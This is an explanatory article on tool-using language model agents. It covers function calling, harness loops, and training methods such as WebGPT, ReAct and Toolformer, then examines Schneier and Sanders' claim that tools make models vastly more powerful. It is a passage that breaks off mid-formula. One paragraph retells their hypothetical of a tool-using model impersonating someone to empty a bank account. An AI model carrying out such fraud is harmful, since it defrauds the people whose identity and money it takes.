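# Tool-using language model agents: why operating simple tools may make a model far more capable

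## How does a language model use a tool?

A tool-using language model agent is a computer system in which a language model operates other software. The model writes a request to run a calculation, search the web or change a file, the software carries it out, and the model continues from the result. Use of such agents began to grow quickly in late 2023, after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened "function calling" to outside developers. Programming and customer support have since become their main commercial uses. In 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that a language model with access to simple tools becomes vastly more powerful than the tools, whether or not the model has intelligence, consciousness or agency. Judging that claim requires knowing what passes between the model and the tool, which is nearly all text.

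A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building an answer one token at a time. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Text outside the window can affect the next token only if training left some trace of it in the weights.

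Each new token becomes input for the next, so a model can write down intermediate results and use them later. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Igniting Language Intelligence*, contrast it with direct reasoning, which goes from the question to the answer in one step. To multiply 48,271 by 9,306, a model using a chain of thought might write down the partial products 434,439,000, 14,481,300 and 289,626 and then add them. Without a chain of thought, the model would have to start with the first digits of the answer.

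A tool is a program outside the model that the model can invoke by writing a text request. Any result comes back as text or images. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that executes these requests, returns the results and manages the contents of the context window. A tool-using agent is a model and a harness running in a loop, where the model chooses each request based on earlier results. Here, "agent" does not imply a mind, and "chooses" means only that the network gives one request a higher probability than another.

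### One call, from question to answer

A model can use a calculator for the same multiplication, but somebody first has to supply the tool. *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, gives the example of a function named `multiply`, written in the programming language Python, which takes two numbers, a and b, and returns their product. A converter turns the function into a description in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. The description gives the function's name, one sentence on its purpose ("A function that multiplies two numbers"), and the name, type and meaning of each argument. The converter ignores the code inside the function, so the model receives only a description of what it can request.

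The harness places this description in the context before the user's question, "What is 48,271 times 9,306?" According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's software inserts the descriptions into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation, in a syntax that OpenAI has trained the model on. The descriptions take up room in the context window, and the customer pays for them as input. As a rough guide, OpenAI suggests that developers offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because accuracy is higher with a small number.

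Now the model generates text. It may begin with a line of reasoning, such as "Need to use multiply." Then comes the tool call itself, a single request with its arguments:

`{"name": "multiply", "arguments": {"a": 48271, "b": 9306}}`

So far the model has only produced a string of characters in the format that its training made probable, and no multiplication has happened. Special markers around the string separate it from text meant for the user. OpenAI documents these markers for gpt-oss, its family of openly released models. The message's heading names the function that should receive it, and the message ends with a different stop token from the one that ends a normal answer. When that token appears, the harness stops generation.

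The harness then reads the request, finds the function with the matching name and runs it with a = 48271 and b = 9306. An ordinary processor does the arithmetic and returns `449209926`. The harness appends this string to the conversation as a new message labelled as tool output, and starts the model again. The context now holds the description, the question, the model's request and the result, from which the model generates its reply, "48,271 times 9,306 is 449,209,926." For gpt-oss, the harness must also return the chain of thought that preceded the call. It normally drops old chains of thought once the model has given a final answer, but here the model is still partway through its reasoning.

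The model matched an English sentence to a function, copied nine digits into the right places and put the result into a sentence. The calculator produced every digit of the answer but received only the numbers, not the question. The harness did only routine processing. If the model had written 9360 instead of 9306, the calculator would have returned 451,816,560, the exact product of the wrong numbers, and no part of this system would have caught the error.

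A tool can be as small as a one-line function or as large as a company's database. *Tool usage*, a tutorial for a program that runs language models from a terminal, gives a model a one-line function that counts a character in a string, then asks how many times r occurs in "strawberry". Whatever the tool's size, the model only requests the call, and another program runs it. As *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." Most tools run on the customer's computer, where the customer's program handles each request. A few, including web search and a code sandbox, run on Anthropic's servers, which feed the results back to the model before the customer sees a reply.

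### From one call to a loop

A calculator question needs a single call, but most work on a computer takes several, because the right second step depends on the result of the first. Suppose an agent has to repair a program using a text editor and a command line (a tool for typing instructions to the operating system). The program contains a function that averages a list of numbers, and the function fails an automatic test that requires the average of an empty list to be zero.

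In the first round, the model writes a command that runs the test. The harness executes it and returns the error, a division by zero on line 12 of `stats.py`. With that message in its context, the model writes a second call to display the file and sees the faulty line, `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, which divides by the length of the list. In the third round, the model calls the editor to replace the line with one that returns zero when the list is empty. The harness saves the file and returns a short confirmation. In the fourth round, the model issues the test command again, and the output is "1 passed". The model then writes a sentence about the repair, and the loop ends because that sentence contains no tool call.

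The loop takes only a few lines of code. In Anthropic's version, the harness checks why the model stopped generating. If the model stopped to call a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result and sends back the whole conversation, including the original messages, the model's replies and all the results so far. The harness exits the loop if the model stopped for any other reason, such as finishing, reaching a token limit or refusing. The model's weights do not change between rounds, and its only record of the error message is the copy in the context.

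*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) expresses the same thing as a formula. An observation, o, is a piece of text from outside the model, and a is an action. At step t the context is c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t), and the model assigns a probability π(a_t | c_t) to each possible next action. In the repair, o_1 is the task, a_1 is the test command and o_2 is the error message. The edit, a_3, depends on a line of code that was not in the context when the task began.

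During a long task, c_t grows and eventually nears the limit of the context window. The harness then has to shorten or summarise the record, and such choices can affect an agent's test score.

### How models acquired the skill

Ordinary text gives a model little practice in calling tools, and none in the format a particular harness requires. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, solved this by having people show the model what to do. They built a text-only web browser for GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, with a short list of commands: search, follow a link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage, and stop. The software ignored any other output but still counted it towards the maximum number of actions. At each step the model received a new written summary of the browser's state, which was its only record of earlier steps.

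People used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, most of them from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce their commands. They also collected about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better, and trained a second network to predict these preferences. The best system generated 64 answers and kept the one that this network scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Much of the system's quality came from this selection, as judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitating model in 68% of comparisons. WebGPT showed that a model could learn to operate a search engine, but the training required thousands of recorded human sessions for a single tool.

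*ReAct* used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without further training in its main experiments. Yao and colleagues instead put a few handwritten examples at the start of the prompt. Each example cycled through thoughts, actions and observations. The actions were to search for a Wikipedia article and get its first five sentences, to look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, and to finish with an answer. A thought also counts as an action, but it changes only the context.

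The results were mixed. On Fever, a set of claims to verify against Wikipedia, the method scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for a chain of thought without any tool. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more articles, it did slightly worse, scoring 27.4% compared with 29.4%. The researchers read 200 HotpotQA transcripts and found that the model had invented facts or reasoning in 56% of the failures without search and in none of the failures with it. But 47% of the failures with search were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and in another 23% the search had returned nothing useful.

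Yao and colleagues reported a larger gain on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, where their method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier, specially trained systems. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. In its experiments, performance came from a close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, not from mixing thoughts and actions, and changes as small as replacing words with synonyms could reduce it. This criticism concerns planning and largely doesn't affect the Fever result, because there the model needed facts that it lacked. But it suggests that a few examples can teach a model the format of a tool call without teaching it much skill in using the tool.

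In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted the model to produce its own training material. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, a large collection of web text and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. Given a few examples, GPT-J proposed places in the text for tool calls and wrote the calls. The researchers ran them all and then had to pick out the useful ones without human judges.

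Their test asks whether a call makes the text that follows easier to predict. One of their sentences reports that out of 1,400 participants, 400, or 29%, passed a test. A model that has reached the word "or" can hardly guess "29%". If the words before it include a call to the calculator with 400 / 1400 and the result 0.29, the guess becomes easy. To measure the difference, the researchers used the loss, a penalty that grows as the probability the model gave to the actual next tokens shrinks. Let L⁺ be the loss when the model sees the call together with its result. Let L⁻ be the smaller of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. They kept the call only if

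L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold they set for each tool. The comparison with a resultless call matters, because the wording of a question can itself give away the answer. Only the five tokens after the call counted, with the nearest weighing most, so that calls landed where their results were of use.

The filter mostly gave sensible scores. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text stated it, scored 2.08. A pointless division of 85 patients by 23 (the 23 was a percentage) scored −0.02. But an irrelevant Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92, because the filter passes anything that happens to help prediction. The method was also wasteful, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

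After further training on the text with the surviving calls inserted, the model solved 40.4% of the problems in ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems. It solved 14.8% with its calls switched off, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size, solved 14.0%. Schick and colleagues write that the model decided to use the calculator in 97.9% of cases across their three mathematical test sets. That overstates its independence a little, because their software started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. They also allowed only one call per input, and the training text contained no chains of calls, so the model could not look up today's date and then use it in a search.

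Reinforcement learning removes that restriction. The model makes complete attempts at a task, with any number of calls up to a limit, and an algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check of the final answer identifies the better attempts, for example by testing whether a number is correct or a program passes its tests. Nobody needs to write out the right sequence of calls. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two dominant approaches, one that applies this method directly and one that first trains the model by imitation. The direct approach often fails with tools because a model without any practice rarely makes a successful call and so has little to learn from. Ye and colleagues instead put a few worked examples in the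 prompt and removed them in stages during training.

In one step of their training, the model receives a question and produces a group of attempts, each a mixture of reasoning, search queries, search results and an answer. An attempt scores 1 for accuracy if its answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Its reward is a weighted average of this score and a score for correct format, with fixed weights. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four attempts is right and all four are equally well formed, the right one gets a positive value and the others get negative ones, so the update makes the right one more likely and the others less likely. The format score also penalizes attempts that never search, and this kind of rule can train a model to make unnecessary calls.

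An attempt like this contains text that the model did not write. If the earlier multiplication were a training problem, the model would write the request with 48271 and 9306 and the final sentence, but the calculator would write the string `449209926` in between. If the update treated all tokens alike, a successful attempt would also push the network towards generating the calculator's output itself or, in a search task, reciting web pages. Ye and colleagues therefore mask the tool results, which means they compute the loss only on the model's own tokens. The model still reads the results, and everything it writes afterwards depends on them.

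*Toolformer* shows what a model can miss when tool results are masked during training. Schick and colleagues trained on the whole text, including the results. Even with tool calls disabled, their model scored 14.8% on ASDiv, compared with 7.5% for the original GPT-J. They surmise that it had learned some arithmetic from the calculator's answers. Long search results contain less that is worth learning, because they change from day to day.

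With the new method, a model of 7 billion weights averaged 49.1% on five sets of difficult questions. The same model scored 19.8% when it answered directly and 28.6% after reinforcement learning without search, though the two training methods also differed in other ways. Commercial developers also train models on particular tools. Anthropic says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own command-line and editing tools, and that Claude calls these more reliably than a custom tool with the same function, but it gives no figures.

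### What the tools are for

Tools in use in 2026 differ enormously in size, but they do five things for a model.

| Function | What the tool supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A result that follows from the request by a fixed procedure | Calculator, code execution |
| Inform | Facts that are in neither the weights nor the context | Web search, database query |
| Remember | Storage outside the context window | Notes in a file, a memory tool |
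| Check | A verdict on work already done | Automatic test, proof checker |
| Act | A change in the world outside the agent | Sending an email, issuing a refund |

Search mainly gives the model information. With code execution, the model writes a short program and the harness runs it in a sealed-off environment. This lets the model do calculations and test earlier results. A command line can do all five jobs. In the repair of the averaging function it ran the test, but it could also have searched the files, saved notes or put the corrected program online. Control of a screen and keyboard lets the model use software that people operate by hand. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with a place to click or words to type. What this tool does for the model depends on the program it is used to operate.

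The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to outside services, such as a calendar, a company's sales records or a payment system. A developer who writes one connection for a service can use it with any harness that follows the standard.

The code interpreter, the command line and the browser are general-purpose tools because a model can use each of them to reach or build many others. A model with a command line but no calculator can write `multiply` in one line. Some harnesses also let code written by the model call tools. In the version OpenAI documents, this code calls several tools, in parallel when that is safe, and condenses their results. Only the condensed result needs to enter the context window, which leaves more room for the rest of the task.

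## What exactly is claimed about tools and capability?

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers proposed connecting a language model to millions of existing programs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define how one program can send requests to another. In their design, *TaskMatrix.AI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the model reads a user's request and outlines the steps. A second component searches a catalogue for programs suited to those steps, the model writes code that calls them, and a third component runs the code. *TaskMatrix.AI* describes the model as a "brain-like central system" and the programs as "sub-task solvers".

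This plan prompted an essay in the magazine *Wired* that August, *Nervous About ChatGPT?*, in which Schneier and Sanders (2023) predicted that teaching models to use tools would do more for AI than any advance so far. Their main example is ordering a pizza. A language model could already suggest toppings and draft what to say to the restaurant, but most AI tools could not place the order. Google Assistant, a voice-operated program then seven years old, could fill in an online form or speak on the phone, but it could not pick a restaurant or guess what the customer wanted. A model with access to past conversations, a calorie calculator, a database of menus and a digital wallet could infer that the customer was trying to lose weight, find a suitable pizza nearby and pay for it.

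In a second example, the model commits fraud. It finds someone's telephone number, records their voice during a call, guesses which bank they use, impersonates them to reset the password and empties the account. The scheme uses an internet search, a voice synthesizer and a bank app, each of which Schneier and Sanders call simple. All three are simple to operate, but a search engine is an enormous system internally.

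These examples are hypothetical, and the essay contains no measurements. Schneier and Sanders wrote that nobody yet knew how such attempts would turn out, because language models "weren't built specifically for the purpose of operating tools". They compared suddenly giving a model access to millions of APIs to letting a toddler loose in a weapons depot. That caveat is now dated because developers train models directly on tool calls, so an agent's success in 2026 can reflect that training as well as its access to the tool.

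Schneier and Sanders make the claim at the end of the essay. They write that people can debate whether language models are intelligent or conscious, or have agency, but AI systems will become more capable tool users "either way". "Some things are greater than the sum of their parts," they continue, and an AI that can operate even simple tools "will become vastly more powerful than the tools themselves". The September repost, Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Tool Use*, has the same wording. The line under the *Wired* headline uses the phrase "exponentially more capable", but the essay gives no rate of growth.

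### Three readings

The last sentence of the argument compares a model that has tools with the tools. To find out what tools add, one would have to compare it with the same model without them. The ending is therefore open to three readings:

- (a) The model and the tool together are more powerful than the tool.
- (b) Together they achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone.
- (c) The gain from the tool is disproportionate. It extends to tasks beyond the tool's own function, and it is large for so simple a tool.

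Reading (a) is the literal one, and it is nearly trivial. A calculator does nothing until someone presses its keys, so any operator that sometimes presses the right ones, even a script of a few lines, gets more done than the calculator alone.

### Why beating the sum of the parts is too easy

Reading (b) has a standard measure. Let V be the number of problems solved on a test within a fixed budget of time, tokens or money. The interaction effect is

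I = V(model and tool) − V(model) − V(tool) + V(neither).

V(neither) is the baseline, the score with no model and no tool. It is usually zero, but it can be higher if, say, a blank answer sometimes counts as correct. V(model) and V(tool) both include the baseline, so subtracting them removes it twice, and the last term adds it back once. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to the wording of prompts, subtracting the baseline and each factor's separate effect from the actual result. In cooperative game theory, the corresponding quantity for two players is the Harsanyi dividend (*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, 2024), which can be positive, zero or negative.

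On a hypothetical test of 100 mathematics problems, a model alone solves 40. A code interpreter alone solves none, because it only runs programs it is given. If the model with the interpreter solves 41, the interaction effect is 41 − 40 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is enough for the pair to exceed the sum of their separate scores. If they solve 90, the effect is 50. In both cases, the effect is just the improvement over the model alone.

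Suppose the tool is an equation solver instead of the interpreter. Thirty of the problems are bare equations that a script can pass directly to the solver, so the tool alone scores 30. The model alone solves 20 of these equations and 20 word problems, while the model with the solver solves all 30 equations and 30 word problems.

| Tool in the invented test | Neither | Tool alone | Model alone | Both | Interaction effect |
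|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter, used badly | 0 | 0 | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| Code interpreter, used well | 0 | 0 | 40 | 90 | +50 |
| Equation solver | 0 | 30 | 40 | 60 | −10 |

With the equation solver, the model gets 20 more answers right, including ten word problems that neither the model nor the solver could solve alone. The interaction effect is still negative because both could solve the same 20 equations alone, and adding their separate scores counts those equations twice. The badly used interpreter has a higher interaction effect, though it adds only one correct answer. So the measure depends heavily on whether the tool can solve anything by itself, which has little to do with how much it helps the model.

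In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006; first published 1974) uses two men building a wall to explain why it can be hard to divide credit for a joint result. If both lay bricks, their contributions can be fairly measured by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be "absurd". A model and a code interpreter are like the second pair. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) has a design that fits this view. The experiment tests an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, with every combination of three aids: a specialised translation model, feedback from Lean's compiler, and search. With no aids, the main model simply answers once. All eight combinations include the main model, so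 the experiment can show how the aids affect one another but doesn't give any aid a score of its own.

Interaction effects are more informative when each part can work without the other, because the interaction could then be either positive or negative. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests agents on simulated office work with two kinds of added support. For the more capable models, either kind alone raised the success rate from near zero to about 55–60%, and adding the other brought little more. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the interaction was −51 percentage points, probably because the remaining tasks were too hard with any amount of support. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) found mostly negative interactions between training for reasoning and training for tool use when both changed the same weights.

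A stricter standard, used in research on people working with AI, requires a pair to outperform the better of its two members. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* reviewed 74 studies and found that, on average, the combinations did not meet this standard. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses those studies. The standard is demanding for such pairs because the person and the AI system can each attempt the task alone. When a model is paired with an interpreter that scores zero alone, the model is the better member, so any improvement over the model's own score meets this standard too.

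Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the units. Suppose the baseline is 10 points, the tool alone gets 20, the model alone gets 40 and the pair gets 80. In points, the interaction effect is 80 − 40 − 20 + 10 = 30. In doublings of the baseline, the tool is worth one, the model two and the pair three, so there is no interaction. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a change of scale can remove any interaction of this sort, in which each factor helps whether or not the other is present. But a useful interpreter raises the score only when there is a model, so its interaction remains, and it passes the test in (b), on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

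### When is a gain disproportionate?

Reading (c) concerns both how broad the gain from a tool is and how large it is. It is the one worth testing because it can be false even when a tool helps.

In *Toolformer*, Schick and colleagues gave their model a calendar that took no input and returned today's date. Their test questions asked for things like the day of the week 30 days ago, which requires the date and also some counting that the calendar does not do. The model answered 27.3% of them correctly, compared with 5.9% with its tool calls disabled and 0.8% for GPT-3 without tools. So the calendar helped the model answer questions that the calendar could not answer alone, although the model still got nearly three quarters of them wrong.

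*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring a tool's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the tool. The paper estimates a gain of more than 20 for Schick and colleagues' model on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, because the model beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Teaching the model to use the tools took roughly 0.1% as much computation as its original training. On open question answering, where it mostly relied on a Wikipedia search, it lost to GPT-3 and beat only a model trained with about seven times as much computation.

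These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other researchers' papers and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a tool as useful overall as five times the training. More training tends to help with many kinds of task, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic.

The tools behind the estimates also differ in how simple they are. On the factual-knowledge test, Schick and colleagues' model almost always called another language model, which others had trained to answer factual questions. A large gain from a tool this sophisticated is hardly disproportionate. The calculator the model used for mathematics could only add, subtract, multiply and divide, and it rounded every result to two decimal places. The mathematics result is therefore better evidence for (c), though it covers only short word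 problems.

### The argument in four premises

Schneier and Sanders do not set out their reasoning in steps. Reconstructed to support (c), it runs as follows:

1. Language models lack certain things, such as exact calculation and recent facts, that simple tools supply.
2. A model can choose the tools that suit a task and combine them.
3. By doing so, it completes tasks that it could not complete alone and that lie outside the function of any one of the tools.
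4. Nobody has to settle whether the model is intelligent or conscious, or has agency, in order to establish premises 1 to 3.

If all four hold, access to simple tools can extend any model's capability well beyond what the tools themselves do. Only experiments on hard problems can show whether the gains are large enough to justify the word "vastly".

Liang and colleagues say models fall short because they see too little specialised data in training and make errors in computations that have to be exact. A model that did just as well without a tool on the same budget would be evidence against premise 1. The premise could hold for one generation of models and fail for the next. In Schick and colleagues' tests, the gap between scores with and without tools stayed wide as models grew, but their largest model, GPT-J, is small by later standards. Larger models may learn to multiply reliably, but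 no model's weights can contain news from after its training.

Premise 2 would be in doubt if models regularly picked the wrong tool, or succeeded only when a person had laid out the steps. In one of Liang and colleagues' demonstrations, a system extends a picture beyond its original edges by calling several programs in turn. The researchers had fixed the order of the steps beforehand, so this is weak evidence that the model can combine tools on its own. Schick and colleagues' model called its translation tool for 63.8% to 94.9% of the questions in most foreign languages, but for only 7.3% of those in Hindi. When they gave tools to smaller models, those with fewer than about 775 million weights did no better with the tools than without, except with the Wikipedia search, which may have been easier to use. Larger models gained from the same calculator, so access to a tool isn't enough to make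 a model more capable.

In the pizza example, no calorie calculator, menu database or digital wallet can choose a meal and have it delivered, and neither can a model that only writes text. Premise 3 requires that an agent using these tools can. An agent that calculated every price correctly but rarely got a pizza delivered would count against the premise. More generally, so would evidence that tools improve the steps they perform, such as arithmetic, without helping agents finish more tasks.

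Premise 4 is about what anyone needs to know before testing the other three. A tester can count delivered pizzas without a theory of consciousness. But if the ability to choose and combine tools always rose and fell with something that people reasonably call intelligence, anyone who denied that models had it would also have to deny that they could use tools well. The words "either way" would then no longer be justified. The smallest models' failure to benefit from a calculator hints at such a link, since the models that did benefit were also better at the tasks without tools, but it has no obvious bearing on consciousness.

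## What can a tool add that more text cannot?

A model without a tool can still write more text. With enough tokens, it can multiply long numbers column by column, check its working and start again when something looks wrong. If extra text always led to the answers that a tool gives, premise 1 would fail, because the model would not lack anything. Several groups of researchers have tried to settle this with proofs, but the proofs cover different kinds of task and some have gaps.

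### Guessing random bits

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, compare a model that only writes text with the same model connected to a tool, such as a Python interpreter. They call everything that follows the prompt x, including any tool results, a trajectory, y. The support of a model is the set of trajectories that it produces with a probability above zero:

supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}.

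This is a generous standard. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so its support contains almost any text, including solutions that it would not write in a billion years of trying. The empirical support leaves out every trajectory less likely than some threshold ε:

supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}.

Both definitions treat each wording as a separate trajectory, so a model could solve a problem on every attempt and still have no solution above the threshold if its wording varied enough.

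Lin and Xu start from an earlier theorem that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot lead a model to a text that initially had zero probability. They prove that a tool removes this kind of limit. For some threshold ε and some family of problems, the text-only model's empirical support is strictly contained in the tool-using model's.

The proof that it is larger uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new input with m random bits and gives the same bits whenever that input is repeated. No formula connects the input to the output, so thinking harder about the input doesn't help. The task is to state the oracle's output for a given input x. A model that can call the oracle copies its answer, while a model that can't has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

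With m = 20, that is about one chance in a million. If the tool-using model produces a particular correct trajectory with probability 0.9, the text-only model produces the same string with probability 0.9 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000086. With any threshold between these two probabilities, the trajectory is in the tool-using model's empirical support but not in the text-only model's.

This part of the proof is sound, but it covers an unusual task. A random oracle is in effect a huge list of coin tosses that only the tool can read. The proof shows that a tool can supply information the model does not have, as a search engine does with this morning's news. It does not show how common such tasks are. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealised version of practical functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. But SHA-256 is a published procedure made up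 of simple steps, so a model could work through it in writing, at great length, without having to guess.

The other half of the theorem, that the tool-using model keeps everything the text-only model had, is less secure. Lin and Xu point out that a model can leave the tool alone, so any text that had a probability above zero still has one. That argument works for plain support, but the theorem concerns empirical support. Suppose the threshold for empirical support is 1%, and the text-only model writes a correct solution in 1.2% of attempts. Given a tool, the model calls it in 40% of attempts and otherwise behaves as before. It now writes the old solution in only 0.72% of attempts, so the solution is no longer in the empirical support.

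This gap can be closed in the oracle task. If the text-only model spreads its guesses evenly, none of its trajectories has a probability above 2⁻ᵐ. Its empirical support is then empty at any higher threshold, and an empty set is contained in every set. The theorem requires only one family of problems, so closing the gap here is enough for it to hold. Tools could still take something away on other problems. Lin and Xu also conclude that plain support grows, but their proof does not establish this, because a lucky guess has a probability above zero and so was already in the plain support.

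### Ten million cases in a few dozen tokens

The second argument is that a tool can greatly shorten what the model has to write, even when the model has all the information it needs. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to ten million. A Python loop can do this in a few dozen tokens, and would take no more for a billion numbers. In prose, the model has to write out each check, which at ten tokens per check takes 100 million tokens. Lin and Xu limited responses in their experiments to 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 checks.

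The formal version of this argument has a budget of B tokens for the prompt, the model's output, and everything that passes to and from the tool. A strategy is the set of all trajectories that use the same core algorithm. It is feasible if the model has a nonzero chance of producing at least one version that uses no more than B tokens. For any budget, if an algorithm's written-out steps multiply as the problem grows while its code stays short, only the tool-using model has a feasible version once the problem is large enough. The printed theorem fixes the problem size before the budget, but the proof needs the opposite order, because a large enough budget can fit the written-out steps for a problem of fixed size. With 200 million tokens, even the ten million checks would fit as prose.

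Another of their examples is a system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, removes one unknown at a time by subtracting multiples of one equation from the others. For n unknowns, writing out every step takes a number of tokens proportional to at least n³, while a call to a numerical library takes a few. But the call is this short only if the million coefficients are already in a file or follow a simple rule. If the model has to type them into the call, the length of the call grows with n².

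The argument depends on the task having no short solution in text. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to ten million, a program can run a loop, but a model can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 and write down 50,000,005,000,000 in a line or two. The theorem still holds, because the formula and the loop are different algorithms and so count as different strategies. But capability is about which tasks a system completes, and the text-only model completes this one. The theorem extends from strategies to tasks only where no shortcut exists, and for most kinds of computation nobody knows how to prove that none does. In practice, the argument is most convincing for searches through many cases with no known pattern, where a human mathematician would also use a computer.

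Lin and Xu again assume that a model offered a tool can ignore it without any loss. This is not quite true even under their own budget, because the tool's description uses up part of it, so a text solution that only just fitted may no longer fit. Training a model to use tools also changes its weights, and experiments have measured drops in performance from having tools available.

Feasibility is also a weak property. A strategy counts as feasible even if the model would write the necessary program only once in a billion attempts. The budget also covers tokens but not the tool's running time. An ordinary processor can do ten million simple checks in seconds, since each one takes far less computation than generating a token with a network of billions of weights. The interpreter's real contribution is doing each step with so little computation, but even this has limits. A loop over 2¹²⁸ cases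 is as short to write as a loop over ten million, so it is also feasible under the definition, but no computer could finish it.

### A universal computer made of prompts

The argument from length no longer applies if tokens and time are unlimited. Two papers on computational universality make this precise, the first for a model with external memory and the second for a model without it.

Both rely on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and the rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists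 generally accept, Turing machines can carry out any computation that a step-by-step procedure can.

A language model with a limited context window cannot perform every computation a Turing machine can if it always gives the same output for the same input. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so the model is equivalent to a machine with a fixed amount of memory. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) added an external memory that the harness could read and write to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, leaving the model's 540 billion weights unchanged. He had this system simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

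The memory holds the contents of the tape, the position of the head and one prompt for each state. Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is over a 0. The harness fetches the prompt for state A and inserts the 0. The prompt begins with worked examples of the notation and ends with two possible results. If the symbol is 1, the machine should write 1, move right and stay in A. Otherwise, it should write 0, move right and go to B. The model outputs the second result as a short line of code. The harness reads this line with simple pattern matching, stores a 0 in the cell, adds one to the head's position and selects the prompt for state B. The cycle repeats until the machine reads a 1 in state J and stops.

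The tape can be millions of cells long, but each prompt contains only one symbol from it. With 15 states and two symbols, there are at most 30 different prompts. State F has the same rule for both symbols, which leaves 29. Schuurmans ran the model at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt should always produce the same output. He tried all 29 prompts and got the correct result each time, so a run of any length should be correct too.

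Under reading (b), the model and memory together achieve something that neither does alone, since neither a fixed model nor a passive memory is universal. But in each cycle the model only picks one of two ready-made results, and a table with 30 entries could replace it. Even this was difficult for the models of the time. Schuurmans describes their behaviour as brittle and reports that some failed altogether. He could not get reliable results from "if-then-else" instructions and had to rewrite every rule without the "else". He avoided a universal machine with only six states and four symbols because each state would have needed three conditions in a row.

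The harness also did part of the computation by parsing the model's output and updating the memory. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, consider this a weakness of the earlier result. They show that a model can do without the external memory if it can generate unlimited text, because the text then serves as the tape. The model reads a window of two neighbouring symbols at the front of a long string and adds its output at the back. The window then moves forward by one symbol, and the process repeats. After passing over the whole string, the window reaches the updated copy that the model has written.

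The researchers translated the same 15-state machine into 2,027 rules for pairs of symbols. They put all the rules into a fixed prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, another Google model, and checked that it applied each one correctly. Sixteen of the rules require the model to add two symbols to the string in one step. If the model always added one symbol while the window moved on by one, the string could never grow, and a machine whose memory cannot grow is not universal.

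This way of generating text is unusual, and some software has to move the window and attach the fixed prompt every time. But the model uses no calculator, interpreter or separate memory. So, in principle, a model that writes enough text this way can do any computation that a tool would perform on information the model already has.

Universality says nothing about speed. In the 2023 design, moving the head one cell to the right takes a single call to the model. In the text-only design, when the string has n symbols and the head stays within it, the same move takes

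n(n − 1)² + 3n

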